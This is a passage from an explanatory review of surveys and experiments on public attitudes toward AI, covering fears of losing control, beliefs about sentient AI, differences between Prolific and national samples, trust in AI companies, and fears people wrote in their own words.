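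Hou and colleagues also call the Doomsday packet's effect on this topic inconclusive, but they based that on comparing answers to the earlier and later statements. The other groups are a better comparison. Agreement fell by 0.21 points less among Doomsday readers than among readers of the language-model packets, and by 0.58 points less than among those who read about recommendation systems. This is some evidence that the warnings made people more likely to expect a loss of control, though only 97 people read them. Doomsday readers also became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and that question was the same both times.

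### What people think AI can feel and do

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans in the AIMS survey credited existing AI with more ability to think than to feel. In 2023, 48 percent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Far fewer people believe that machines already have feelings. In the late 2024 survey, 17 percent of American adults said sentient AI existed, 45 percent said it did not and 38 percent were unsure. If opinion did not change much between the surveys, at most about a third of the people who thought AI likely to cause extinction also thought sentient AI already existed, so most of them must have been thinking of future systems or of a danger that does not depend on feelings.

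*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers, surveyed in May 2024. It defines subjective experience as having one's own point of view from which to perceive and feel things. The table gives the median estimates of the chance that an AI system would have it.

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
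| Already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The two groups gave surprisingly similar forecasts, although only 6 percent of the invited researchers took part. Both gave a median of 2050 for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent. Respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey expected sentient AI much sooner, within about five years, and superintelligence within a similar period. AIMS asked people to guess a number of years, while Dreksler and colleagues defined the term carefully and asked about probabilities. These differences in method can move the answer by two decades, which suggests that most people are not firmly committed to their forecasts.

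The groups disagreed more about what a machine without subjective experience could do. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it.

This difference affects what people should expect of superintelligence, which would outperform humans at nearly everything, including judging cases. Someone who believes that a good judge must have feelings, and that no machine ever will, has a reason to think superintelligence impossible. If an AI then proved to be an excellent judge, that person would have to give up one of the two beliefs. Accepting that a machine could have feelings might be frightening, since 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI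 without it. The Corion experiments suggest that much of this fear is about independence, but Dreksler and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons.

### Does using AI reassure people?

Chapman University found that heavy users worry less, which fits the idea that familiarity calms people. But among the later students in Budapest, ChatGPT reassured some, while its fluency unsettled others.

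Differences between two survey samples show why it is hard to settle how experience and ideas about machine minds shape expectations of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares responses to the late 2024 AIMS survey from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults and from 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the Prolific group, 64 percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the national sample. The Prolific group also felt less threatened by AI, scoring 4.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 for the national sample. Only 11 percent of the Prolific group thought sentient AI already existed.

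Experience does not readily explain why the Prolific group felt less threatened by AI than the national sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis examined which differences between the samples could account for the gap. Their results imply that people who often read or watched material about AI felt less threatened, while people with more experiences of AI felt more threatened. Those experiences included talking to an AI, reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with friends. Together, the differences they measured predicted that the Prolific group would feel slightly more threatened than the national sample, so something they did not measure must explain the gap.

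The causes could also run the other way. Worry may lead one person to buy a book about AI ethics, and enthusiasm may lead another to try every new chatbot. Fear also grew as AI use spread. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 51 percent of Americans thought AI might harm them personally and 65 percent thought it might harm future generations. The sense of threat had grown by 2023, after ChatGPT introduced millions of people to the technology. Using it may have reassured some of them, but the news may have alarmed them more. Researchers could test the effect of use by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot for several months, then asking everyone how likely they think a takeover is.

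The Corion experiments, the language experiment and Dreksler and colleagues' survey of the public all recruited participants through Prolific, so they may understate how threatened Americans feel. Support for banning sentient AI, for example, was 57 percent on Prolific and 66 percent in the national sample. Differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, because both groups came from Prolific. Even so, reading about Corion might have a larger or smaller effect on people who have never talked to a chatbot.

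### Trusting the company and trusting the machine

Only 23 percent of American adults said in 2023 that they trusted AI companies. Such distrust can make people more afraid of an AI takeover or less. Someone who thinks a company is careless may expect it to lose control of its AI, while someone who thinks the company is dishonest may dismiss its warnings about extinction as marketing and expect no takeover. If the two reactions were equally common, researchers might find no link between distrust and fear in a survey, even though distrust had influenced both groups.

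Trust in AI companies is separate from beliefs about the technology. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, might be sure that a company means well but doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. Her son might think AI will always follow orders but fear the people giving them. Both would say they were worried, but only Ruth would expect machines to take over. A good survey would therefore ask separately whether the companies are honest, whether they are competent and whether a superintelligence could be controlled. Researchers could also describe the same AI to everyone but randomly vary whether they say a company, a university or a government built it.

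The experiment by Hou and colleagues hints that the two kinds of belief can change independently. Readers of the Doomsday packet lost confidence in safety testing, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, while every other group gained slightly. Yet when the Doomsday readers ranked developers, users and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms, developers' average position hardly changed. But blame is only loosely related to trust, and many of the cases were everyday mistakes, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, so the rankings don't show whom people would blame for a takeover.

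### Fears in people's own words

A survey question about extinction puts the idea into people's heads. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) instead had 330 American adults write their own fears and hopes on a website before they saw anyone else's. The sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The paper compares their answers with the views of 100 influential people in AI, taken from 2023 interviews in *Time* magazine.

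Members of the public feared that AI would get out of control and saw few benefits, while influential people talked more about regulation and saw many. The fear of losing control therefore doesn't come only from pollsters' questions, though "out of control" could describe either a machine that seizes power or a technology that spreads faster than lawmakers can respond.

The study is less useful for ranking that fear against others, because Moreira and colleagues merged nearly identical answers before they looked for themes. Suppose 40 people wrote that AI would take their jobs, and five people each described a different way of losing control of it. After merging, the jobs answer could count once and the control answers five times. The method therefore shows the range of people's fears better than how common each one is. Polls with a fixed list, such as the ABC poll in which extinction ranked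 well below job losses, are better for ranking fears.

Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people emphasise regulation to distract from their interest in making money. That may be true of some, but others may call for regulation because they fear losing control. The interviews also differed from the website in that *Time*'s journalists tailored their questions to each person's achievements, so a founder would naturally have talked about what a product could do.

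Among the people on *Time*'s list, academics, younger people and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. But the women and people of colour on the list often disagreed with their counterparts in the public sample. A government that wants to know what these groups expect from AI would learn more by asking them than by inviting a few prominent members to a summit.
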